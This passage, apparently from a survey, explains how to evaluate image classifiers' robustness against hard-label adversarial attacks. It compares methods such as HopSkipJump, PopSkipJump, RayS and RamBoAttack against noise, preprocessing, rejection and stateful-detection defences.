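Voting needs many more queries closer to the boundary. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.45, a vote over 25 answers is still wrong 31% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 270 queries. A fixed number of votes also wastes queries on images far from the boundary, where one answer would be enough.

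Byun and colleagues tested voting with HopSkipJump on their noisy CIFAR-10 network, counting an attack as successful if the perturbation had an L2 size of at most 1. Without the noise, the attack used 10,000 queries and succeeded on 89.2% of images.

| Total queries per image | Success without voting | Success with voting |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 votes) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 votes) |
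| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 votes) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 votes) |

Byun and colleagues stress that voting does worse on a limited budget, which matters to an attacker who pays for each query. The last row matters more for measuring robustness. Without voting, raising the budget from 50,000 to 200,000 queries increases the success rate by only two points, so the attack appears to have converged. But voting finds adversarial examples for another 15.6% of the images, and its success rate is still climbing.

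Voting helps some attacks but not all. With ten votes and ten times the queries, the Boundary Attack's success rate rose from 20.0% to 32.9%, but Sign-OPT's fell from 22.8% to 21.9%.

Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging cannot recover the original network, because a network's average output on noisy copies of an image differs from its output on the clean image. That is true, but the attacker has to fool the defended model, including its noise, so that model's average behaviour is the right target. Byun and colleagues also found that the noise changed the labels of 19% of HopSkipJump's queries without voting and 41% with 20 votes, which they count against voting. The increase could equally mean that the attack was working better, since an attack that locates the boundary more accurately submits more images close to it, where noise changes labels more often.

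### Chance errors that make the estimate too low

A failed search can only make a deterministic model look more robust than it is. If the model is randomised, an attack can also record a chance misclassification as an adversarial example, and its distance estimate is then no longer an upper bound on the true distance.

Tramèr and colleagues found an extreme case in a generative classifier, which scores each class partly by how well it can reconstruct the image from random internal codes. With the default of ten codes per class, the scores varied so much that the classifier mislabeled unperturbed test images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the label came out wrong, which gives a perturbation of size zero. At an error rate of 5%, this works within 50 queries 92% of the time.

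If one wrong label counts as success, such a model has almost no robust accuracy at any perturbation limit. This result doesn't measure the effect of perturbations, though it may be fair for a system that lets attackers retry freely. Tramèr and colleagues found the problem when trying a few thousand random perturbations per image cut the MNIST version's accuracy to below 50%. The cause was randomness in the model's scores, not sensitivity to noise in the image. Drawing more codes fixes the problem but slows down every classification.

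Hard-label attacks are prone to counting random errors as successes because they keep the smallest perturbation that ever changed the label. If a model mislabels a harmless image once in a thousand queries, a run of 10,000 queries will contain about ten false successes.

One false success can also ruin the rest of the search. Suppose RayS has a valid example at an L∞ distance of 12/255, and a query at 6/255 returns a wrong label by chance. RayS then takes 6/255 or less as its best distance and will normally reject a direction whose boundary is really at 7/255. Accepting the false result understates the model's robustness, but an evaluator who rechecks the image, finds the original label and counts the image as robust at 8/255 overstates it. This may be partly why RayS greatly overestimated the robustness of Kulkarni and Weng's noise-adding defence.

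Evaluators can restore the upper bound by defining success as a probability. Let p(x′) be the probability that a query at x′ returns a wrong label, and choose a threshold τ. The true distance becomes

d_τ(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖ over all valid images x′ with p(x′) ≥ τ.

With τ = 0.5, the model must misclassify the image at least half the time. To estimate p(x′), the evaluator needs fresh queries after the attack has finished, because the attack may have kept the image only due to a lucky answer. If 70 of 100 fresh queries return a wrong label, p(x′) is probably between 0.61 and 0.79. The evaluator also needs to report τ, since on the generative classifier τ = 0.05 would give many images a distance of zero, while τ = 0.5 would not.

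Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a similar measure, the border distance. They draw a line from the original image through the attack's final image and measure the distance along it to the point where the original and wrong classes are equally likely. Finding that point requires white-box access, which they use only to score the attack. They prefer the border distance to robust accuracy when comparing noise levels, because noise changes a model's accuracy even without a perturbation.

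### HopSkipJump on region-based classification

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on only one randomised defence, region-based classification, which takes a majority vote over randomly shifted copies of an image. The attack's convergence became unstable because the binary search had trouble locating the decision boundary.

By default, the search on an MNIST image stops after 15 halvings for L2 and 20 for L∞. Chen and colleagues raised the stopping threshold to 0.01 of the initial range, so the search stops after only 7 halvings and skips the steps where chance errors are most likely. With 2,000 queries, the attack then succeeded on 82% of images at an L∞ limit of 0.3 and 93% at an L2 limit of 3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it performed about as well as a white-box attack tailored to the defence, but it converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary models.

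These results only weakly support Chen and colleagues' claim that stochastic gradients do not hinder HopSkipJump. The limits are generous for MNIST, and the defence already takes the vote over random outputs that the attacker would otherwise have to take, so only images very near the boundary get unstable labels. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that defences of this type even help attackers estimate gradients more accurately.

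### PopSkipJump

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested HopSkipJump without that help. They took an MNIST network and replaced 5% or 10% of its answers with random other labels. The table shows each attack's median border distance as a multiple of its own median without noise. (The paper gives these distances on two scales that differ about a hundredfold, which does not affect the ratios.)

| Attack | 5% of labels replaced | 10% of labels replaced | Median queries at 10% |
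|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 34 | 34 | 27,551 |
| Boundary Attack, 3 votes | 32 | 32 | 82,677 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.5 | 6.0 | 13,108 |
| HopSkipJump, 3 votes | 1.3 | 2.2 | 40,813 |
| PopSkipJump | 1.05 | 1.08 | 17,931 |

The Boundary Attack fails even with voting. Three votes reduce an error rate of 5% to 0.7%, which still leaves about 200 errors in 27,000 decisions. A few wrong labels probably move the attack to the correctly classified side of the boundary, where further errors let it drift towards the original image. Its final perturbation would then be small but point in an almost arbitrary direction, along which the real boundary is far away. An evaluator who looked only at the perturbation's size would think the attack had done very well.

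PopSkipJump, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' own attack, adapts HopSkipJump to noisy labels. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the search line:

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(s(x − z)).

Here x is the position on the line, σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, z is the position of the boundary, s is the steepness of the curve, and ε is the error rate that remains far from the boundary. Each round has three stages:

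1. The attack starts with a range of possible values for z, s and ε. It queries the point whose label should reveal most about them, updates their probabilities and repeats. One misleading answer shifts the probabilities but does not rule out part of the line for good.
2. It stops searching when further search queries would save fewer probes than they cost.
3. It uses the estimated noise to calculate how many probes will give the same cosine that HopSkipJump would reach on a deterministic model, and then takes a step in the estimated direction.

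PopSkipJump's probes are also much longer. On CIFAR-10, their length is about 55% of the current distance from the original image, compared with 0.03% for HopSkipJump. In Chen and colleagues' theory, short probes are better because the boundary may curve, but in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' tests on deterministic networks, the longer probes did not make HopSkipJump noticeably worse.

PopSkipJump's longer probes may matter more than the calculation in its third stage. HopSkipJump with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to reach the same distance, but it improved greatly when it used the same probe length. On a deterministic network, changing the number of probes per round hardly affected the distance reached for a given number of queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that their formulas are not essential to the attack's success.

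Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then ran PopSkipJump on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four kinds of randomness: Gaussian noise on the image, random cropping and resizing, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network), and labels drawn at random according to the network's probabilities. After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median border distance was almost the same for every kind and level of noise, and matched HopSkipJump's on the network without noise. They concluded that these defences add almost no robustness to hard-label attacks.

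That conclusion concerns the position of the boundary, but noise also increases the number of queries the attack needs. At high noise levels, PopSkipJump may need a million queries per image. Like an ordinary binary search, it also assumes that the label changes only once along the line. The S-shaped curve fitted almost every image that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked, but a defence that creates thin wrong-label regions could make the label change more than once.

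### How much protection does small noise give?

Small noise looks like an excellent defence against standard attacks. On ImageNet, Byun and colleagues' noise reduced HopSkipJump's success rate from 99.6% to 8.4% at 20,000 queries and an L2 limit of 5. The noise lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by less than one percentage point.

On CIFAR-10, doubling the defense's noise to 0.02 raised HopSkipJump's success rate from 22.7% to 30.1%, while accuracy without an attack fell by three percentage points. More noise should not make the attack's search easier, so some of these successes may be chance errors by the model.

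Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated the effect of small noise because it ignored how attackers might respond. In their analysis, an attack's success depends on the ratio of the defence's noise to the attacker's step size, so an attacker can compensate by taking larger steps. Most of their tests use score-based attacks, such as NES, which estimates gradients from random steps. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when its step size and the noise were both 0.01, but it failed on 48.4% of images when the noise was 20 times the step size. Repeating each query ten times, with ten times the query budget, reduced that failure rate to 34.2%.

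Larger steps also make the gradient estimate less accurate, so Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of repeats for each attack. With noise of 0.02 on a larger CIFAR-10 network, this tuning removed most of the protection against NES and Square Attack, which then failed on only 5.0% and 11.6% of images. It removed much less of the protection against two other score-based attacks, SimBA and ECO, which still failed on 54.9% and 68.8%.

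PopSkipJump's results on Gaussian noise suggest that Byun and colleagues' low success rates also reflect failed searches more than a distant decision boundary. But PopSkipJump tested different networks, so its results do not give the correct figure for Byun and colleagues' defence.

Some recent defences avoid using new randomness for each query. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which targets score-based attacks, rejects a randomised version of its method because an attacker could repeat a query until two different outputs appeared. *ADS-C* (2026), a method for stopping people from copying a classifier through its outputs, states that repetition can undo "any defense that randomizes per query". Repetition can also work when the attacker sees only hard labels, but it can take hundreds of queries for a single point near the boundary.

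Both methods instead alter the output in a way that depends only on the input, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query. If a defence altered labels like this, the model would again be deterministic under a hard-label attack, but its boundary might be very irregular. The attacker could then query many neighbouring images instead of repeating one, much as Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over noisy copies to defeat k-WTA.

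## What if the defence alters, rejects or blocks the attack's queries?

Random noise can give the same image different labels when it is queried twice. Image processing can turn many different images into the same one before the model receives them. Other defences reject images whose classification seems uncertain or that resemble earlier queries. Any of these can stop a hard-label search even if there are adversarial examples close to the original image.

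### Changes the model never sees

Suppose a system accepts photographs of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, but its classifier takes only 224 × 224 pixels. The simplest way to shrink an image, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest, so fewer than 5% of the pixels reach the model. Changes to the discarded pixels can't affect the label, but they still count towards the distance. If an attack spreads its changes evenly over the whole photograph, the changes to discarded pixels make the L2 distance about 4.6 times (1,024/224) as large.

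In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured almost exactly that increase. HopSkipJump's average distance on an ImageNet classifier rose from 3.6 without resizing to 16.5 with it.

Rounding wastes queries in another way. With sixteen brightness levels, neighbouring levels are 0.067 apart. At an L2 distance of 1 from a CIFAR-10 image, a HopSkipJump probe typically moves each value by about 0.000006, so nearly every value rounds as before. The binary search has usually stopped where a single value is about to round differently, so the probes show which way to move that value but very little about the other 3,071.

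Sitawarin and colleagues built attacks that take the processing into account. For cropping and resizing, the attacks search over the small image the model receives, then calculate the smallest change to the full-size photograph that produces it. For rounding and compression, they estimate directions from the part of each change that survives the processing. The attacks still use only labels, but they require knowledge of the processing, which an evaluator testing their own defence already has.

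The table gives average L2 distances for HopSkipJump on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 5,000 queries each.

| Processing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
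| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Bilinear resizing makes the system look seven times as robust as the bare classifier, but adversarial examples exist at an average distance of 6.0 or less. Part of the rise from the bare classifier's 3.6 to 6.0 may be a real gain in robustness, because bilinear resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of four old ones, and shifting that average can take an L2 change up to twice as large as shifting one pixel directly.

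With JPEG compression, the first estimate is at least six times too high. An evaluator whose attack ignored the compression would think it had made the system 2.5 times as hard to fool, but the better attack needs less than half the distance measured on the bare classifier. This doesn't prove that compression makes the system easier to fool, because the bare classifier's distance of 3.6 is also an upper bound and comes from a fairly small query budget.

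In targeted tests with QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump, Sitawarin and colleagues found that distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attack that ignored the processing never matched the one that accounted for it. Knowing the processing mattered more than choosing a better attack. On the system with nearest-neighbour resizing, Sign-OPT, the weakest of their three untargeted attacks, reached a distance of 5.8 when it accounted for the resizing, compared with 16.5 for HopSkipJump when it did not.

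Accounting for the processing does not always restore the original distance. When a neural network compressed the images, adapting HopSkipJump to the compression reduced its average distance only from 25.1 to 15.8. Learned compression may add some real robustness, or it may hinder even the adapted search. It isn't possible to tell which from these figures.

Some defences process images to stop attackers from exploiting the resizing step. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) tested these defences with a hard-label attack that accounts for scaling and found most of them ineffective.

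Rounding makes evaluation especially difficult because it also removes the gradient. A gradient-based attack and a hard-label attack can then both fail because of the rounding, and their shared failure can be mistaken for evidence of robustness.

### An "unknown" label

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that HopSkipJump and all other hard-label attacks of the time had to query the model near its decision boundary. They suggested, but did not test, that a defender might exploit this by adding an "unknown" label for inputs whose highest class probability is low.

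If a defence can answer "unknown", the evaluator must decide whether that answer counts as a successful attack. Suppose a network's label changes at distance 4 along some line from the original image. With the "unknown" option, the system returns the original label up to 3, "unknown" from 3 to 5, and a wrong label beyond 5. An evaluator who counts any change of label reports a distance of 3, while one who counts only wrong labels reports 5. The option therefore appears to weaken the system under the first rule and strengthen it under the second, although the network is the same.

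This holds for any deterministic network to which someone adds a rejection option:

distance to any changed label ≤ distance without the option ≤ distance to an accepted wrong label.

The first inequality holds because every image that the network previously misclassified now gets either a wrong label or "unknown". The second holds because every image that still gets a wrong label was misclassified before. HopSkipJump counts any label other than the original as a success, so if its code treats "unknown" as another class, it will report the smallest of the three distances.

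Whether to count a rejection as a success for the attack depends on what happens next. If a person reviews the uncertain cases, a rejection may do little harm. If the system has to act at once, a rejection may be as bad as an error. Evaluators who don't count rejections as successes also need to report how often the system rejects unaltered images, since a system that rejected everything would never return a wrong label.

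The option to answer "unknown" may hinder the search less than Chen and colleagues feared. In the example, the model's answer changes from "unknown" to a wrong label at distance 5. An attack that treats "unknown" as a failure can follow that boundary like any other decision boundary.

### Defences that switch on near the boundary

A system can also leave confident predictions unchanged and defend only low-confidence inputs. At the decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can exceed 50%, but most ordinary images get much higher confidence. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) report that about 90% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images had a confidence above 90%. They therefore apply an existing defence, such as random noise or JPEG compression, only when the confidence falls below a threshold.

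The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with noise of standard deviation 0.05. The attack is PopSkipJump, the version of HopSkipJump for noisy labels, with an L2 limit of 3 and 20,000 queries per image. Robust accuracy is measured on 100 images that the undefended network classifies correctly.

| When the system adds noise | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 47% |
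| Confidence below 80% | 94% | 59% |
| Confidence below 97% | 87% | 64% |
| Always | 82% | 71% |

Zimmer and colleagues highlight a 29-point gain in accuracy without an attack, with a one-point loss in robust accuracy. This compares the second row with constant noise of 0.07, which scored 65% without an attack and 60% under attack. But constant noise of 0.05 beats 0.07 on both measures. Compared with noise of 0.05, the second row gains 12 points in accuracy without an attack and loses 12 points in robust accuracy.

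The comparison is fairer when both settings have 94% accuracy without an attack. Constant noise of 0.02 then gives a robust accuracy of 53%, and the best selective setting gives 62%. With only 100 images, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 10 points.

The first row raises a more serious doubt, because an undefended CIFAR-10 network should have almost no robust accuracy at an L2 limit of 3. Chen and colleagues reported that HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.12, one twenty-fifth of that limit, within 20,000 queries on a network of the same design. The mismatch is larger on ImageNet. Zimmer and colleagues measured 97% robust accuracy for an undefended network at a limit of 21, while HopSkipJump's median on a network of the same type was 0.84. Unless the two papers measure distance on different scales, PopSkipJump was failing on many images even without a defence.

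Zimmer and colleagues tested JPEG compression against SurFree, a hard-label attack that tries different directions without estimating a gradient. They report that selective compression raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21% to 55% without reducing ordinary accuracy. But on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, robust accuracy at one compression setting was 90% with a confidence threshold of 70%, 51% with a threshold of 80%, and 94% with a threshold of 90%. Real robustness is unlikely to vary so erratically, so the attack's search probably succeeded at some thresholds and failed at others.

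Such a defence also leaves every confident answer unchanged, so any adversarial example that the original network misclassifies with high confidence still fools the defended model. A hard-label attack may have trouble finding one because it has to cross the protected region, but an attacker who finds one another way does not have to cross that region.

### Detecting an attack in progress

Hard-label attacks submit thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) describe an early defence based on this difference in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. The system records each account's queries, and a small network converts every image into a short list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. If a new query is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar earlier ones, the system reports an attack and can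 close the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images.

In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.05, the Boundary Attack succeeded on every image, using 14,720 queries on average and triggering 288 detections. A label-only version of NES also always succeeded, with 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. In both cases the system raised an alarm about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier images before it can react.

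Other systems look for similar queries across all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. One of them, Blacklight, refuses to classify such queries. Its designers estimated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for the system to clear its records each day, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023). Feng and colleagues adapted existing attacks to four detection systems, including Blacklight and the 2019 system, and the best of these attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time.

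Stricter detection also flags more honest users, such as those who upload successive frames from a security camera. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rates of a general class of stateful defences and analyses how the trade-off between detection and false positives affects an attack's convergence.

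Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, add a second test to try to ease the trade-off. Their system first collects similar queries, then checks whether the model's scores for them follow a trend over time. An attack chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores for its queries tend to drift, while those for camera frames should not. In tests with five attacks, the average detection rate was 1.00, and the average false-positive rate was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, compared with 0.31 and 0.42 for Blacklight's default settings. Lee, Fang and Chang's system identified attacks within about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

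Lee and colleagues also ran two of Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks against the first stage of their system. Neither succeeded within 50,000 queries on any of 20 images from each collection, though Lee and colleagues do not rule out success with more queries. The attacks may also have been poorly tuned, which would make their failure weaker evidence that the new detector is robust. In the same tests, they never beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and beat it only 35% to 55% of the time on ImageNet, far below the best rates Feng and colleagues had reported.

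### A robust model or a costly service?

Detecting an attack's queries leaves the model's decision boundary unchanged, so the true distance from an image to that boundary stays the same. The Boundary Attack succeeded on every image that Chen, Carlini and Wagner tried, so their classifier had no measurable robustness to it at the limit they used. With their detector running, each successful attack needed about 288 accounts. If they had stopped every attack at its first detection, they could have reported a robust accuracy close to 100% for the same classifier.

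Chen, Carlini and Wagner avoided this mistake by measuring the number of detections. They assume that each account has some practical cost, such as a valid phone number or credit card, and multiplying that cost by 288 gives the price of an adversarial example. This can be useful protection for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. It does not protect the model from someone who can search for adversarial examples elsewhere, because the detector looks for a series of queries and using a finished example takes only one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot stop such transfer attacks and suggest combining it with a defence that can.

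An evaluator who controls the system can measure the model's robustness and the detector's effect separately. Running a hard-label attack with the detector off gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial image. Running it again with the detector on shows how many queries, accounts or days an attacker would need. The evaluator should then submit the final image from a fresh account with no stored queries, because the detector may otherwise reject it simply for resembling earlier queries.

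Refused queries also need to be recorded separately in the results. If the attack's code treats a refusal as a changed label, it will record false successes. If it treats a refusal as the original label, the search will go wrong and the distance it reports will probably be too high.

An attack can also become easier without any change to the model. Feng and colleagues raised the success rate from near zero to almost 100%, though the classifiers behind the detectors were as robust as before.

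## How much does the estimate depend on the attack, its norm and its query budget?

The choice of attack matters just as much when no detector blocks queries. Chen and Gu ran three hard-label attacks, with up to 40,000 queries per image, on a CIFAR-10 model with standard adversarial training. They repeated the test on a model trained with TRADES, a variant that gives up some ordinary accuracy for more robustness. The table shows robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.031 and the average L∞ distance to the decision boundary that each attack found. Projected gradient descent has no distance because it searches only inside the limit.

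| Attack | Standard: accuracy | Standard: distance | TRADES: accuracy | TRADES: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | – | 85.4% | – |
| Sign-OPT | 85.1% | 0.202 | 84.0% | 0.196 |
| HopSkipJump | 76.8% | 0.060 | 71.6% | 0.064 |
| RayS | 54.0% | 0.038 | 57.3% | 0.040 |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 50.6% | – | 56.3% | – |

On the standard model, Sign-OPT's average distance is more than five times RayS's. Projected gradient descent fooled the model on 36.8% of the images, RayS on 33.4%, HopSkipJump on 10.6% and Sign-OPT on 2.3%. An evaluator who had run only Sign-OPT would have called the model almost perfectly robust. Even the figure from projected gradient descent is probably several points too high, judging by AutoAttack's lower result on the best-known model of this kind.

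Which model looks more robust also depends on the attack. TRADES has higher accuracy under projected gradient descent (by 5.7 points) and RayS (by 3.3), while the standard model has higher accuracy under HopSkipJump (by 5.2) and Sign-OPT (by 1.1). Sign-OPT hardly succeeded on either model, so its ranking mostly reflects their accuracy without an attack. TRADES looked worse under HopSkipJump because the attack's search worked better on it, fooling TRADES 47% as often as projected gradient descent did but the standard model only 29% as often. HopSkipJump's average distances, however, put TRADES slightly ahead.

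With 1,000 images, a difference of three or four points could be due to chance, so the RayS results alone would not establish the ranking. The differences under HopSkipJump and projected gradient descent are larger and go in opposite directions.

### Attacks designed for L2

Chen and Gu attribute Sign-OPT's poor results to the norm. Sign-OPT minimizes L2 distance to the boundary, which can lead it away from the nearest example in L∞. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has two adversarial examples. One changes all 3,072 values by 0.03, which gives an L2 distance of 1.66. The other changes 100 values by 0.1, which gives an L2 distance of 1.0. Sign-OPT favors the second because its L2 distance is smaller, but its changes are more than three times the L∞ limit. The evaluator then counts the image as robust, although the first example is within the limit.

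The estimate also depends on the shape of the perturbation. RayS changes every value by the same amount, but Sign-OPT builds its directions from random vectors whose values follow a bell curve. The largest of 3,072 such values is typically nearly four times their root-mean-square size. A perturbation of this shape with an L2 length of 1.66 would therefore have an L∞ size of about 0.11, compared with 0.03 if every value changed equally.

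Chen and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran OPT, Sign-OPT's predecessor, on an undefended ImageNet network. As the budget rose from 1,000 to 20,000 queries, OPT's median L2 distance fell from 33.60 to 5.26, but its median L∞ distance fell only from 0.287 to 0.248. HopSkipJump has a separate version for L∞, whose median distance fell from 0.057 to 0.007.

Even using its L∞ version, HopSkipJump did 22.8 points worse than RayS on the adversarially trained model. Testing on an undefended model would not have revealed this gap. Chen and Gu measured success rates of 99.7% for HopSkipJump and 99.8% for RayS on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with the same perturbation limit and 10,000 queries. An undefended network's decision boundary is usually so close to the input that even a poor search direction reaches it within the limit.

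Results can differ greatly even between two tests of the same attack. Chen and Gu report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.9% of images at an L∞ limit of 0.05 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with 10,000 queries. When Chen and colleagues, who developed HopSkipJump, tested it on a ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of the images were well within that limit. They used only 100 images, from ten classes, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Liu and colleagues got 21.0% with 5,000 queries in 2026, close to Chen and Gu's figure. A difference in code or settings is a more likely cause, and if so, HopSkipJump's results on defended models may depend on the same details.

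### How the budget mixes robustness with search speed

Chen and colleagues also recorded how the L2 distances on the ImageNet network shrank as the attacks made more queries. These are medians for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

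HopSkipJump's estimate for the same model falls by a factor of nearly 12 as the query budget grows, and the attack has still not converged after 25,000 queries. The best attack for checking that estimate also depends on the budget. OPT's distance is less than half the Boundary Attack's after 5,000 queries but almost twice as large after 20,000.

On an undefended MNIST network, HopSkipJump's median fell much less, from 2.46 after 1,000 queries to 1.48 after 20,000. The ImageNet network therefore appears four times as robust as the MNIST network after 1,000 queries, but little more than half as robust after 20,000. The same reversal can happen when an evaluator compares two defences.

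A simple model shows how. Suppose that after q thousand queries an attack's distance estimate is

d + c/q,

where d is the true distance and c measures how hard the search is. Defence A has d = 1 and c = 10, and defence B has d = 2 and c = 4. After 1,000 queries the estimates are 11 for A and 6 for B, so A seems much more robust. The estimates are equal after 6,000 queries. After 20,000 they are 1.5 and 2.2, and B is correctly ahead.

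A defence can raise c without raising d, for example by making the boundary rougher or by accepting larger images. Chen and colleagues suspect that the number of queries HopSkipJump needs depends on image size and the smoothness of the boundary. An evaluator cannot tell from one measurement at a fixed budget whether a defence has increased d or c. Real searches do not follow this formula exactly, and some get stuck at an estimate above d, however many queries they make.

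In Xu and colleagues' tests of two undefended ImageNet networks, Inception-v4 and Swin Transformer, the robustness ranking reversed as the query budget grew. HopSkipJump's mean L2 distance was 44.53 for Inception and 45.86 for Swin after 2,000 queries, but 11.65 and 10.64 after 10,000. Two other attacks with 10,000 queries gave opposite rankings, with larger gaps. The Evolutionary Attack, which adapts its random steps to past successes, gave 10.84 for Inception and 15.74 for Swin, while Xu and colleagues' ARS-OPT gave 9.30 and 7.21. Inception takes larger images, which affects both the search and the L2 distance, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two designs. But the true mean distances have only one order, so some of these rankings must be wrong.

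Published query counts can also mislead, because they usually cover only successful attacks. On MNIST, OPT needed 3,261 queries on average and Sign-OPT needed 3,784, but OPT succeeded on 20.9% of images, compared with 62.8% for Sign-OPT. Chen and Gu explain that OPT's lower average comes from the most vulnerable images.

Some attacks also stop as soon as they get within the chosen distance limit. This saves queries and does not affect robust accuracy at that limit. But the final distances are weak evidence of robustness at smaller limits, because the attack did not continue reducing them.

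### Starting points and local minima

More queries do not help a search that has stopped at a local minimum. To find such cases, Vo and colleagues attacked every CIFAR-10 test image towards each of the nine other classes, 90,000 pairs in all. They then retried 100 of the pairs on which attacks had stalled, using ten different starting images for each. The final distances varied widely with the starting image.

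The best starting image differed between attacks. When the goal was to make the network label a particular car as a dog, the Boundary Attack did better starting from one picture of a dog, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better starting from another. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a starting image that works well for one attack will work well for another.

RamBoAttack is designed to escape local minima by changing how it searches. It first runs HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT until the distance to the original image falls by less than a set amount. It then picks small square blocks of the image at random and moves their values towards the original, keeping a change if the new image is closer and still gets the target label. The changes get smaller after each pass over the image, and when this stage stalls too, Sign-OPT refines the result. Changing a few blocks at a time lets the attack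 leave a point where small changes to the whole image no longer seem to help.

The next table shows L2 distances after 50,000 queries on 900 targeted pairs spread evenly over the CIFAR-10 classes. The RamBoAttack row is for the version that begins with HopSkipJump.

| Attack | Mean distance | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.399 | 0.319 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.420 | 0.267 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.460 | 0.273 |
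| RamBoAttack | 0.300 | 0.260 |

RamBoAttack's median is only 5% below HopSkipJump's, but its mean is 35% lower. HopSkipJump does well on most pairs but very badly on a few, which raise its mean and barely affect its median. The Boundary Attack has the worst median of the four attacks but a better mean than Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump.

RamBoAttack also left only about a tenth as many pairs with distances above thresholds of 0.9 to 1.1. Some of the other comparisons favour RamBoAttack because they use pairs chosen for its rivals' failures. To check for this bias, Vo and colleagues collected 115 pairs on which RamBoAttack had done badly, and it still found smaller perturbations than the other attacks.

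Most of this evidence comes from targeted attacks on undefended networks. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where the search can end in any wrong class, RamBoAttack did about as well as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. It also did no better than them on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where it succeeded on about 43% of images at an L2 limit of 1.0 with 25,000 queries. Either local minima matter less on that model, or changing blocks does not help the attack escape them.

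With 10,000 queries or more, all three attacks beat Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on the adversarially trained model. This doesn't show that they match a strong gradient-based attack. The white-box attack did worse despite having more information, so it may have needed better settings. Vo and colleagues ran it once, with the same settings they used throughout.

RamBoAttack had a clear advantage against region-based classification, the randomised voting defence. Randomness disrupts HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT when they try to locate the decision boundary precisely, a step that RamBoAttack's block stage does not need.

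Liu and colleagues give more direct evidence that the starting direction matters on a defended model. They attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network with the same search and budget of 500 queries each time, changing only the starting direction. The success rate was 16.5% from Gaussian noise, 36.5% from a picture of another class and 45.0% from RayS's usual start. The robust accuracy measured at this budget therefore depends heavily on where the attack starts.

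### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues' own attack, DPAttack, is an L∞ method that builds on RayS. It uses the frequencies in the original image to choose its starting direction, which takes no queries. It cuts the image into small blocks and splits each one into coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG compression does. It then adds random amounts of each pattern, with more of the patterns that vary more across the image, and keeps only the signs of the resulting changes. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, the average L∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.518 in RayS's starting direction.

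DPAttack then flips signs in groups that follow the pattern of its first direction, while RayS flips them in equal blocks. The table shows success rates on the same ResNet-50 at an L∞ limit of 0.05. ADBA, a 2025 attack, also builds on RayS but saves queries by comparing two directions at a time.

| Queries allowed | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
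| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The advantage is large with 50 queries and gone by 5,000. This matters to an attacker who pays for each query, but an evaluator who can run 5,000 queries would get the same estimate from RayS.

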